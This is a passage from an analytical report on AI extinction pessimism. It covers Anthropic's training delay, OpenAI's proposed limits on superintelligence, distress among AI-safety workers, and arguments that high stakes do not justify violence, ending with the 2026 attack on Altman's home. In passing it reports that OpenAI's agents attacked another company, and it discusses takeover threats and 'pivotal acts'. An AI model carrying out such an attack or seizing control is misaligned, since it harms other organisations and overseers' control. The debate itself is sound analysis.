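These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the wait continues throughout the period of fast progress. The figures for the longer wait also make the generous assumption that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even so, the delay falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. To gain that much time, the agency would have to lengthen the wait considerably, or his other proposals would have to achieve more than this one. One of those proposals would let regulators block models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

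### Whether Anthropic had other reasons

Critics have offered less flattering explanations for Anthropic's restraint. Karpf, who wants stronger regulation, pointed out in September that Anthropic was calling for a slowdown while it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The American Conservative argues that strict rules would create a cartel, because only rich, established companies could afford to comply. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, which answers part of this complaint, but it would still burden a start-up once it caught up with them.

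Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a programmer's blog, raises the more basic problem that Anthropic is the only source for both the plan and the delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. The blogger still believes that Anthropic postponed something. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a document for investors filed on 26 October, where a false statement could bring legal penalties.

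Anthropic said in that document that the purpose was to protect the model from theft. A company with no interest in extinction would also want to stop rivals from stealing its most valuable product. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, and a company worried about lawsuits might do the same. Both decisions are weak evidence about whether argument persuaded anyone, because either concern for safety or self-interest could have led to them.

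The staff transfers are more informative. Researchers who could have been making the next model more capable are now trying to make it safer, and a competitor gains from every month they spend on this. The 14-day wait also gives up something useful, though not much. If Amodei is right, Anthropic has made a larger sacrifice before. Tech Trenches quotes him as saying that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He revealed this months afterwards, too late to help him win customers in the spring.

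However, Anthropic released new versions of its models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Its share price rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. As Tech Trenches acknowledges, some investors had to buy that day because the shares were joining a major index, so the rise doesn't prove that the announcement was good for business. Still, it is hard to argue that investors punished the company for its caution.

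Amodei most likely believes what he says about the danger and has acted on it mostly when the sacrifice was bearable. This is more than the strong version of the pessimists' claim allows, but it is roughly what one would expect from their account of incentives, in which people who accept the argument still can't risk falling far behind.

### The others in the race

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence may become. They argued that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if nobody could understand it. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its own future. Altman said this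 was not a natural position for him to be excited about.

OpenAI exists to build such systems, so this is a large change in what its leaders say. The company will also publish its models' progress in predicting text, a rough measure of their general ability that it had treated as commercially sensitive. It hopes the whole industry will use such measurements to decide when a developer must prove its safeguards are adequate before going further. So far, this is a proposal for rules and has not slowed any developer down.

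OpenAI also complained that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its pause in September had a "real competitive cost". The complaint fits the game in which two laboratories would both hold back if they trusted each other, but a laboratory that preferred to race might complain in the same way, since it would also find it useful to blame its rivals.

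Google may be less inclined to wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Amodei's proposals, says that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic also released models in those weeks, so this is weak evidence of how fast either company is training the next ones. But Google has made no apparent equivalent of Anthropic's delay or OpenAI's pause, and the pessimists always said that one group going ahead would be enough to cause extinction.

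Amodei has come to a similar conclusion about voluntary restraint. He now says that a single company that does not comply could endanger the public, and that only a law can ensure that every company does. But in the passage Lifland quotes, he calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and the benefits are so great. Lifland would rather pause as soon as possible, use the time to seek an agreement with China, and resume slowly only if the negotiations failed. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China.

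### When debate has no money riding on it

We can't use the laboratories' behaviour to judge how well argument alone works, because people there have careers and fortunes at stake. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to avoid this problem in its smaller debate, held in 2023 between equal numbers of worried and sceptical people. The participants spent about eight weeks reading, questioning one another and looking for their most important disagreements, and many put in dozens of hours. At the end, the worried group's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 was still more than a hundred times the sceptics' estimate.

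This supports Soares's doubts about persuading anyone quickly, and suggests that even many hours may not be enough. It also counts against the common suspicion that researchers at AI companies who remain unconvinced must be greedy or dishonest, since sceptics with no stake in an AI company can also listen for weeks without changing their minds. However, the institute chose people because they disagreed, so they were probably harder to persuade than a typical engineer who has never thought about the question.

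Their stubbornness contrasts with Amodei's change of mind. He had known the arguments for a decade, and was persuaded when AI began to do something he could connect with them. If this is typical, arguments are most useful for teaching people in advance what a warning sign would look like. This offers little reassurance to the pessimists, who think the last and most important warning may come too late for anyone to act on.

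### What would count as success

Anthropic has said that it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Either side could explain training starting on time, because the company may have finished the work. If the company extended the delay for a long time while a rival moved ahead, without an accident or lawsuit forcing it to, that would be very hard to reconcile with the belief that developers always give in to competition. Outsiders would need a way to check the dates, which the embedded evaluators could provide.

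Pessimists would have a stronger case if Anthropic abandoned its 14-day wait as soon as a competitor overtook it, or if the laboratories publicly praised legislation but lobbied against every bill that would bind them. Pessimists should commit to such tests beforehand, because otherwise they can dismiss each concession as too small, just as an optimist can treat each one as the start of a trend.

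The sides also need to agree on how long a slowdown has to be. Two extra years would fit Amodei's description of what could greatly reduce the risk. MIRI would regard two years as a failure because it thinks alignment may take several generations of researchers. MIRI might also be right about the developers but wrong about the outcome, if Congress and other governments imposed a strict limit that the laboratories had resisted. Persuasion would then have worked on the people MIRI chose to address in 2024, without anyone having to persuade the developers.

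## What the pessimism does to morale, health and personal plans

In his 2022 post "Death With Dignity", Yudkowsky told people who thought AI would probably cause human extinction to keep improving humanity's chances even if everyone was going to die. Some who replied were in despair, and others wanted to start work.

### How readers took "Death With Dignity"

One reader of the post was moved to tears and asked how to cope with the idea that humanity is doomed. This reader guessed, without data, that such thoughts badly hurt between 10% and 40% of AI researchers. Another reader said that seeing so many people vote for the post felt like going crazy, and didn't expect it to make anyone happier or more productive.

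A third reader had just read a research report whose plan for alignment looked unworkable. The report and Yudkowsky's post together convinced this reader that nobody knew what to do. The reader therefore decided to try to solve alignment personally, apparently starting with four days of thinking and then continuing as a hobby. Someone else had also decided not to leave the problem to the experts, and was rather happy at the thought of living to see a utopia.

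Both of the motivated readers seem to have assumed that experts had the problem under control, so learning otherwise made their help look more valuable. A researcher who already worked on alignment full time would have learned only that the work was less likely to succeed. We can't tell from the comments which reaction was more common, because people who gave up had little reason to comment. Nobody seems to have checked whether the new recruits kept going.

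### Taylor's breakdown in 2017

Taylor had chosen MIRI over a higher-paying job at Google so that she could work on alignment, and she thinks she did some of her best research at MIRI. In October 2017, about four months after leaving MIRI, she had a psychotic break, during which she believed that she was intrinsically evil and had already destroyed large parts of the world. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two more in a halfway house, and was then severely depressed for months.

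In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she connects these delusions with what people had told her at work. For over a year they had encouraged her to take seriously the possibility that even a blog post about AI forecasting could destroy the world. She then came to believe she could destroy everything with subtle movements of her mind. Her job also required her to think about unlikely futures in which an AI tortured enormous numbers of people. In *Occupational Infohazards* she calls her delusion of creating hell "a natural extension of this line of thought".

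Taylor thought the main problem was being mostly unable to talk about the disturbing ideas she was exposed to, rather than the exposure itself. MIRI's secrecy also made her suspicious of her own motives, since it seemed to make more sense if the researchers were bad people who couldn't be trusted with information. The best example she could recall of MIRI's leaders looking after her mental health in this respect was a referral to someone who could teach her to keep secrets, which she didn't take up. She has since found herself healthier and calmer the more she can talk about what happened.

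If Taylor is right, an organisation could protect its staff by letting them talk freely, without forbidding the ideas. But she experienced the ideas and the secrecy together, so we can't tell from her case how much harm either would have done alone.

Scott Alexander offered a different explanation in his original comment on *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. He wrote that Taylor had belonged to a group around Michael Vassar, the friend who doubted that institutions could coordinate well enough to do the harm MIRI feared. He said the group saw ordinary society as hopelessly corrupt, and its members tried to free themselves from it through difficult conversations and, at least sometimes, psychedelic drugs. Many readers seem to have been persuaded, since the vote score of Taylor's essay fell from over 200 to 61, while Alexander's comment reached 382.

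Taylor answered that she had taken psychedelics before she talked much with Vassar. She already thought that people around her were acting harmfully, and found it a relief to discuss this with him. She also knew of at least two other former MIRI employees who had experienced psychosis without talking to him much. She considered him one small influence among many, and thought the structure of the situation mattered so much that blaming individuals made limited sense.

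Her account includes other likely causes of the breakdown. She was using psychedelics to try to fix several deep psychological problems at once, which she later called overly ambitious. She also lost days of sleep, and she notes that sleep deprivation commonly causes psychosis. Because all of these things happened in the same few months, her case alone cannot establish which of them caused the breakdown.

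The other cases Taylor mentions add little evidence. She counted at least three more people in the immediate social circle of MIRI and CFAR who had entered psychiatric institutions. The US National Institute of Mental Health estimates that 2.6% of American adults have bipolar disorder in a given year and 1.1% have schizophrenia. At those rates, a circle of 200 people would include about seven with one of these illnesses, although many of them would not need to go to hospital. Nobody knows how large the circle was or how many cases Taylor missed, so four hospital stays could be unusually many or about the expected number. Someone who spent six years at CFAR and then MIRI wrote that their experience was very different from Taylor's, but did not conclude that her account was false.

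### Distress among people who work on AI risk

Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Soares on the Clearer Thinking podcast, has surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes about their psychological difficulties. He told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that 60 to 110 people had answered each question. According to *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the median respondent reported six problems. Just over half said their problems harmed their effectiveness at least moderately. The most common problem, reported by 68%, was difficulty switching off from work.

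These figures are hard to interpret without similar figures for other demanding jobs. Lenny's Newsletter, a publication for people in tech, found significant burnout among 55.7% of the tech workers it surveyed, up from 44.7% before. A commenter on the forum post used an AI model to collect figures for academics, some of which appear below.

| Problem | Greenberg's respondents | Comparison group |
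|---|---|---|
| **Burnout** | 59% | 55.7% of tech workers |
| **Impostor syndrome** | 60% | 42% of 302 Australian PhD students, for frequent impostor thoughts |
| **Hopelessness or depression** | 29% | 24% of 15,626 PhD students, for clinically significant symptoms |
| **Anxiety or worry** | 54% | 17% of the same PhD students, for clinically significant symptoms |
| **Thoughts of leaving** | 45%, including thoughts of cutting back | 51% of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, because of mental health at work |

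The surveys asked different questions. Far more people worry than have clinically significant anxiety, so the gap between 54% and 17% is not evidence that AI risk makes people ill. Few of Greenberg's respondents seemed to have a clinical disorder. Most were still functioning but struggled to rest and stay motivated. Greenberg's sample was also small and self-selected. Even with 80 people picked at random, the true rate of burnout could easily be anywhere from 48% to 70%, and people with problems probably had more reason to answer.

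The commenter who collected the academic figures suspected that much of the distress came from long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers, and that blaming the exceptional importance of the work flattered the people doing it. Someone replied that academics face poor pay and a shortage of jobs, whereas AI safety is fairly well funded, so similar rates of distress suggest that the danger itself contributes. The first commenter then pointed out that many people in AI safety live from one short contract to the next. According to a 2025 estimate, organisations devoted to AI safety had about 1,100 full-time staff, while research fellowships were projected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 places in 2026, many of them lasting only a few months.

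People who see the distress first-hand also differ about its cause. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, by a psychotherapist who treats people in the field, says that several of their problems are highly specific to it and that fear of doom is only one of them. But a therapist mostly meets people who have sought help. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* reports a fair amount of burnout at Constellation, an office shared by many AI safety organisations, where its writer spent the summer of 2026. Ambitious people on temporary contracts might burn out just as much if their work had nothing to do with a dangerous technology.

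Greenberg's survey could help to settle this, because some of his respondents work on animal welfare and may not expect human extinction. If they were just as burned out as those working on AI, fear of extinction would probably not be the main cause. The forum post assumes that the AI safety workers resemble the rest of the sample, but its author had not checked. Comparing people with the same kind of job but different estimates of the risk would be better still.

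### A large danger and a hopeless one

A person can think a danger is very large and still think something can be done about it. Suppose Ann puts the risk of extinction at 50% and thinks a project she could join would lower it to 49%. Ben puts the risk at 20% and thinks nothing anyone does will change it. Ann is much more pessimistic about the outcome, but she has a strong reason to work on the problem and Ben has none.

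The psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues have studied how beliefs about the end of the world relate to people's response to global dangers. They surveyed more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada, according to the University of British Columbia's release *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. Petrova's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026) describes the main survey, of 1,409 American adults from several religions and none. It measured how soon people expected the end, whether they thought humans or a divine or supernatural force would cause it, how much personal control they felt they had, and whether they expected the end to be good or bad. Each person then read about one kind of global risk, such as pandemics, nuclear war or unregulated AI. They rated its severity and said whether they would support extreme measures against it,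 such as martial law or spending a huge share of the national budget.

Nearly a third expected the world to end in their lifetime. Those who thought the end was close considered the risks more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures. This is the opposite of what one would expect if believing in doom simply made people give up. People who expected a divine or supernatural force to end the world were less willing to support such measures. They may have thought resisting was useless, though some may have thought it was wrong, or welcomed the end.

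AI pessimists believe that the end is near and that people will cause it, so this evidence suggests they should be more eager for action than most people. But supporting martial law in a questionnaire takes much less effort than working for years on a problem that seems hopeless. Only about 280 people would have read about technological risks, and few of them are likely to have shared MIRI's views. Petrova gives the direction of the associations but not their size, so they could be too weak to matter. The patterns held when the researchers allowed for neuroticism and political conservatism, but a single survey can't show that the beliefs caused the attitudes.

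Climate activists have dealt with the same problem for longer. In the discussion of "Death With Dignity", a member of Scientist Rebellion, a group of scientists who protest about climate change, wrote that despair had paralysed enough people to become a main threat to the group's work. The group responded with training and dedicated teams, and asked members which activities were both useful and sustainable for them. The member said that burnout had fallen, and that people didn't need optimism to find the kind of hope that leads to action. This is one member's impression, without figures, but it suggests that a group can help its members keep working without telling them that the danger is smaller than they think.

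Most research on anxiety about AI concerns jobs. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a review, describes work by Zheng and Zhang in which employees who believed AI could replace them were more emotionally exhausted, partly because their work interfered more with family time. Confidence in one's own abilities partly protected against burnout. It might protect AI safety workers less, because someone who fears for their job can retrain or look for another, but it is harder to act on a fear of extinction.

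Feeling in control doesn't always help, though. Ben thinks that nothing he does matters, but in 2017 Taylor feared that a blog post or even a stray thought might doom everyone. Billet told DW, the German broadcaster, that people who believe they have a personal role in the apocalypse can bear threats that distress others, if they also expect a utopia afterwards. The reader who looked forward to a utopia after reading "Death With Dignity" fits that description. Taylor also believed that she had a role, but she expected it to be a terrible one.

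Rodriguez (2026), who interviewed Greenberg for 80,000 Hours, summarises his view that fear suits short bursts of effort but does harm when it lasts for months or years. This supports Salamon's advice about emergencies and applies however large the danger is.

### Pensions, children and careers

In the 2025 LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a user called Valentine lists remarks he hears from people who worry about AI. Some see no point in saving for retirement because they don't expect to live that long. Others ask whether it is ethical to have children who they think probably won't grow up.

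Suppose a woman who is 30 at the start of 2027 can put $1,000 into a pension until she retires at 65, in 2062. If her savings grow by 4% a year after inflation, she will have about $3,950. Suppose she also agrees with Coxon and Amodei that there is about a 10% chance of AI killing everyone by the end of 2030, which is 2.6% a year if spread evenly over four years. The effect on her pension depends mostly on what she expects after 2030.

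| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance that she reaches 2062 | Average value of her $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 100% | $3,950 |
| **2.6% until the end of 2030, then none** | 90% | $3,550 |
| **2.6% every year until 2062** | 40% | $1,570 |
| **10% every year until 2062** | 2.5% | $99 |

The second column excludes ordinary causes of death, and in the third her savings are worth nothing if everyone dies. If the danger passes after 2030, she still has nine tenths of the reason to save. If it continues at the same rate for the rest of her career, it lowers the average as much as cutting her return from 4% to 1.3% a year would. She might then reasonably save less, or prefer savings she can spend before she retires. The average falls below the original $1,000 only if the yearly chance of extinction is above about 3.8%.

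Even then, the average may understate the case for saving. If she saves and everyone dies, she will have had slightly fewer holidays, but if she doesn't save and survives, she could be poor for twenty years. The case is weaker if she might survive into a world where AI has made everyone rich or made her savings worthless. Still, saving nothing makes sense only if a person is very confident about both the danger and its date.

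The same yearly figures give a child born at the start of 2027 a 90% chance of surviving AI to the age of 18 if the danger ends after 2030, and 62% if it never falls. At a constant risk of 10% a year, the chance is 15%. Parents can't decide whether to have the child from these numbers alone, because they also have to judge whether a happy life that might be short is worth starting. People who put off having children for five years to wait for more evidence may also find that they no longer can, whereas someone who stops paying into a pension for five years can make up much of the difference later.

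Beliefs about AI can affect study and work. One commenter on Valentine's post knew a student who had planned to work on alignment and absorbed the idea that everyone must work at full speed or die. The student took on far too much and had a complete breakdown. Another commenter had been working about as hard as possible since 2015, and expected to keep much the same pace whether AGI came five years sooner or fifteen years later. This commenter had chosen their projects and enjoyed them, and thought their low periods had more to do with their surroundings than with forecasts.

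Someone with a 90% chance of living past 2030 has most of the usual reasons to finish a degree. AI could also make a profession obsolete without hurting anyone, but that is a better reason to study something adaptable than to stop studying. Leaving a degree early to work on AI safety is also risky. MATS, a programme that trains researchers for the field, followed up 18 people five months after they finished an extended stay. Three had jobs at established organisations, three were unemployed, and most of the rest were doing independent research or a PhD. Eighteen people are too few to give reliable rates, but the results suggest that a student who drops out may not find a stable job.

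### A date to reconsider

Valentine, who joined the rationalist community in 2011, proposed that LessWrong's users reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 still feels much as it did in 2025. He accepted that the danger might be real, but he compared the way people talked about AI to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever while repeating itself. He worried that in 2028 people would find that their timelines had been slightly too short and that AGI was still imminent.

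He also suggested that this might happen because some people carry a very early pain that they can't recognise as their own, and see it in the world instead. When they meet, they confirm to each other how terrible things are. This brings some relief, but the pain remains, so the next description has to be worse. They may be describing a real danger and still exaggerate it, because on some level they want someone to respond to their distress. He thought that frightening people made sense if their house was on fire, but not if it was sinking into quicksand over decades, since they would end up exhausted as well as trapped.

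Several commenters objected that this explanation offers a reason why people might believe in the danger without showing that they are wrong. One remarked that the danger of superintelligence doesn't depend on whether the scientists who warn about it were held enough as babies. Valentine replied that he wanted people to agree on signs that would show whether he was right. Another commenter proposed measuring people's moods with a standard questionnaire before and after they became convinced of the danger, and seeing whether those who took up exercise or meditation were more likely to stop believing in it. If fear sustains the belief, making people calmer should weaken it, so Valentine's explanation would look much less likely if they became calmer and went on believing.

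It may also be hard to tell whether Valentine's condition has been met. Since he wrote, OpenAI's agents have attacked another company and Anthropic has delayed training a model. A pessimist could say that the situation no longer feels as it did in 2025, but Valentine could reply that it would always seem to have escalated, just as a Shepard tone always seems to have risen.

The main objection is that the date is too early. The first commenter on the post said that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, and that few expected anything terrible to have happened by 2028. Valentine admitted he hadn't known that *AI 2027*, which he had relied on, was unusually early. Survival until 2026 is hardly evidence against a forecast that puts most of the danger after 2030. Similarly, if nothing terrible has happened by 2028, that should count much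 more against the forecasts of people who expected disaster by then than against other forecasts.

Some commenters agreed that people were exhausting themselves but saw no reason to wait until 2028 to slow down. One thought that most people should relax now and work harder as the end came closer, rather than work flat out until 2028 and then relax.

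## Whether stakes this high loosen ethical limits

Someone who stops paying into a pension because they expect extinction mostly risks their own future. But the same expectation can also seem to justify acts that people normally think wrong, such as lying, sabotage or violence. About eight billion people are alive, so lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. Hardly any wrong that one person could commit does as much harm as 80 million deaths, so almost any act that lowers the risk by that much seems permissible.

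### What the calculation leaves out

Governments routinely multiply a risk by the number of people exposed to it, for example when they decide whether a road needs a crash barrier. But engineers can estimate that risk from records of many similar roads, whereas nobody has measured how an act of sabotage changes the chance of extinction, so the person who wants to commit it has to supply the figure.

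Suppose a pessimist thinks a harmful act would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, saving 80 million lives in expectation. A friend persuades her that there is only a 50% chance that AI is as dangerous as she believes. This halves the expected benefit to 40 million lives, which still looks enormous. When the friend asks how the act would work, she concedes that it has a 10% chance of succeeding and a 15% chance of backfiring and raising the risk by a point, perhaps by turning the public against everyone who shares her fear. On average the act now raises the risk by 0.5 × (15% − 10%) × 1 point, or 0.025 points, which is 2 million lives lost. Her doubts about the act turned the expected gain into a loss, whereas doubt about the danger had only made it smaller.

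She also has to compare the act with the best alternative. If lawful campaigning would lower the risk by three points, and her act would discredit the campaigners enough to halve that effect, she would lose one and a half points of risk reduction to gain one.

Her opponents can use the same reasoning. About 60 million people die each year. An enthusiast who thinks AGI would prevent a third of those deaths could count every year of delay as 20 million lives lost, and conclude that he is justified in threatening people who campaign for a pause. If everyone may break the rules when their own estimate of the stakes is high enough, the most confident people will break them most often, whether or not they are right.

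Harmful acts also damage trust. In the game between two laboratories, holding back was worthwhile only if each thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that the other would too. A laboratory that fears sabotage has good reason to admit fewer outside evaluators, and a government that has caught campaigners lying will doubt their next warning. Even a mild ethical breach can do damage, and Soares now thinks he should have been candid about OpenAI.

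Many philosophers think some duties don't depend on how many lives are at stake. In a standard example, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting his organs. Most people think she must not. Some philosophers hold that no number of lives would make the killing right. Others accept that a large enough number would, and if any number is large enough, eight billion is. But if killing someone lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the victim would certainly die, and the death would have only about a 1% chance of preventing extinction.

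The usual rules of self-defence permit force only if it is necessary and likely to stop the threat. This applies even if AI developers, by endangering everyone, are more like attackers than like the surgeon's visitor. Killing an executive would leave the company's staff, computers and investors in place, and its rivals would carry on. The pessimists insist that many groups would build AGI, so on their own view violence against one developer would not make anybody safe.

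### Yudkowsky's case for restraint

Yudkowsky has long argued against breaking ordinary rules for the greater good. His 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, gives an evolutionary reason. Our ancestors often gained by seizing power, and they were more convincing if they sincerely believed it was for the good of the tribe. He argued that people who conclude that breaking the rules would benefit everyone should therefore distrust that conclusion, however honestly they reached it. Yudkowsky accepted that a mind without this flaw might rightly kill one innocent person to save five, but he refused to say the same of himself, because humans can't be as certain of the facts as the example requires.

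In another essay that year, *Ethical Injunctions*, he argued that people should follow some prohibitions even when breaking them seems right, because they are much more likely to be mistaken than to have found a real exception. Suppose that killing an innocent person is right in one out of every 1,000 situations in which somebody considers it, and that a careful thinker always recognises that one case but wrongly approves of killing in only 1% of the others. When she concludes that she should kill, there is only about a 9% chance that she is right. Better reasoning would help, but someone in a desperate situation is likely to reason worse than usual.

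In "Death With Dignity," Yudkowsky wrote that other people could safely be around him while the world was ending, because he would do something extreme and unethical only if it would save the world. He was sure that no such act would save it.

Critics of the pessimists reply that this restraint is inconsistent with believing extinction is nearly certain. If everyone is going to die in five years, killing someone takes five years of life from them instead of forty, and the killer has less to fear from a long prison sentence. A violent act with a tiny chance of preventing extinction might then look better than doing nothing. Some critics conclude that pessimists who reject violence can't really believe their own forecasts.

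Stakes this high do not loosen ethical limits, because a person can be nearly certain of a danger and still not know what would reduce it. Many environmental campaigners were right that pollution was dangerous, but those who fought nuclear power may have made climate change worse by keeping coal plants open. Yudkowsky expects unforeseen obstacles to ruin most clever schemes, and that reasoning applies to violent schemes too.

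The critics have a better point when they object that his restraint depends on a prediction that extreme acts will fail. He has given good reasons for that prediction, but it holds back only people who believe it. A less cautious reader could accept his forecast of extinction and feel sure of having found the one plan that works. A person who thinks murder is wrong whatever it achieves has a firmer reason to refuse.

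There is also some tension between trusting one's reasoning enough to put the probability of extinction above 90% and distrusting it when it recommends breaking a rule. The best defence of doing both is that other people can challenge a forecast for years before anyone acts on it, but no one can reverse a killing after finding a flaw in the argument for it.

### The unilateralist's curse

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV and have to decide whether to publish what they know. If each of them can publish alone, the one most optimistic about publishing effectively decides for the group, and that person is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

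Suppose that 20 people can each carry out a harmful act alone, and each has a 5% chance of misjudging it as good. The chance that all 20 judge it correctly is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance that somebody does it is 64%. With five people the chance would be 23%, and with 100 it would be over 99%. Nobody needs to be malicious or unusually foolish. To bring the chance that any of the 20 does it down to 5%, each person would have to be wrong only about once in 400 times.

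As with the laboratories, the chance is lower if the mistakes are linked. If all 20 people learned about AI from the same few writers, it would be closer to 5%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggested several ways to prevent one member of a group from acting on a mistaken judgement. The group can pool its information before anyone acts. Each person can demand much stronger evidence than if they were deciding alone, or leave the decision to the group or to an institution. A person can also treat the fact that nobody else has acted as evidence against acting. For example, suppose an act is equally likely to be good or bad, and each well-informed person would approve of it 60% of the time if it were good and 5% of the time if it were bad. Someone who considers only her own favourable judgement should be 92% confident that the act is good. If she then learns that four equally informed people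 independently decided against it, her confidence should fall to 27%.

Some acts are safer than others for one person to decide on alone. When Coxon resigned and published his reasons, readers could check what he said and he could still have corrected a mistake, opportunities that a violent act does not leave.

Pessimists use the same arithmetic when they argue that one reckless laboratory is enough to kill everyone. Anyone alarmed by it in that case should also apply it to people trying to save the world.

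### Pivotal acts

The unilateralist's curse seems to count strongly against a pivotal act, the single drastic action that Yudkowsky thought necessary in 2022, because a small group would decide by itself that its AGI was safe enough to use and that everyone else had to stop. Such an act also resembles the seizure of power for the good of the tribe that he had warned against in 2008.

Critch, who had warned Yudkowsky about self-fulfilling pessimism, criticised the idea in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He thought that merely planning such an act would do harm. A laboratory that intends to shut down all the others by force gives them a reason to race, and may give a government a reason to seize its work. Its staff may also fall out over the plan, since not everyone who joined to do research will want to help impose one company's will on the world. Critch preferred to leave enforcement to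 people outside the laboratory. Developers could demonstrate what their systems could do, and governments could then regulate all developers, including the one that had raised the alarm.

Defenders of pivotal acts reply that they would also prefer governments to act, but don't expect them to do so in time. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Soares noted that governments had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, even though the coronavirus pandemic had just killed millions of people and some scientists suspected that such research had caused it. He doubted that governments would do better after a smaller disaster involving AI. Yudkowsky challenged his critics to name a milder act that would still stop everybody else and that an AI weak enough to be safe could carry out. He thought none existed.

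This is a serious reply if the only choice is between a pivotal act and extinction. But it shows only that waiting for governments is dangerous, and a pivotal act requires trusting an AGI that Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to align. By his own account of the first critical try, a group that attempted the act too early would probably kill everyone. Critch's worry about racing also applies long before anyone has an AGI to use. Taylor recalls that MIRI wanted to reach AGI first, which shows how easily a plan to save the world can lead a group to join the race.

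MIRI's later campaign for a worldwide ban moved it closer to Critch's position, although it would consider most regulation far too weak.

### Force under a treaty

The moratorium that Yudkowsky called for in *Time* in March 2023 would also have involved force. He wanted governments to track sales of advanced chips and limit the computing power anyone, including their own armed forces, could use for training. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data centre, he thought the signatories should be willing to destroy it with an airstrike. He also thought they should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Some readers concluded that he favoured violence against AI companies.

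A law backed by the threat of force differs from an attack by a private person. Governments announce a treaty's limits beforehand, so a developer can avoid force by complying. Officials have to justify their decisions to courts, voters or other governments. A private attacker decides alone what is forbidden, who has violated it and how to punish them, and his targets can't know what would satisfy him or the next attacker.

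A treaty can also reverse the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five governments must all approve a strike, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly approving one. The chance that all five wrongly approve is about three in ten million. But they will also block some justified strikes. If each has an 80% chance of recognising a justified strike, all five will approve it only 33% of the time.

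Governments share intelligence and make the same mistakes. In 2003 several believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but the invading forces found none. Striking a country that never signed the treaty is also much harder to defend than enforcing it against a country that did. The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and a data centre that might produce a dangerous AI years later probably does not count as an attack.

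State force can also do far more harm than any private attacker. A strike with a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed a billion people would kill 10 million people on average. The governments ordering it would have to rely on the same kind of expected-lives argument, with the same uncertain figures, though they would at least have to defend those figures to one another first.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

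Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It started a small fire on a gate and injured nobody. Less than an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. Authorities say he had travelled to the city intending to kill Altman (Associated Press, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with*, 2026). According to a federal complaint, he was carrying a document that discussed AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction".

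Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home will remain* reports eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard, attempted arson, and possession of an incendiary device. The state charges carry sentences of 19 years to life. Federal prosecutors have also charged the suspect with possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives.

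Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. The Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* reports that his public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI. She attributed his actions to a mental health crisis and said that prosecutors had charged him excessively. His parents said that he had never harmed anyone and had recently developed mental health issues.

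At a bail hearing that month, Ward said Moreno-Gama had started seeing a psychiatrist in February. The prosecutor replied that he had planned the attack for weeks, and complained that the defence had blacked out most of the doctor's report it handed over. Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously mentally ill, but kept him in custody to protect the public.

In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were trying to identify a woman who had telephoned the accused man's hotel, in case she had helped him. Nothing has so far shown that she did. At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which allows some defendants to receive treatment instead of going to trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF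 home appears* (2026) adds that his lawyers were not seeking diversion at that point, and that Ward said he had acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial. By late October he had pleaded not guilty to the federal charges as well, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), which still called him the accused.

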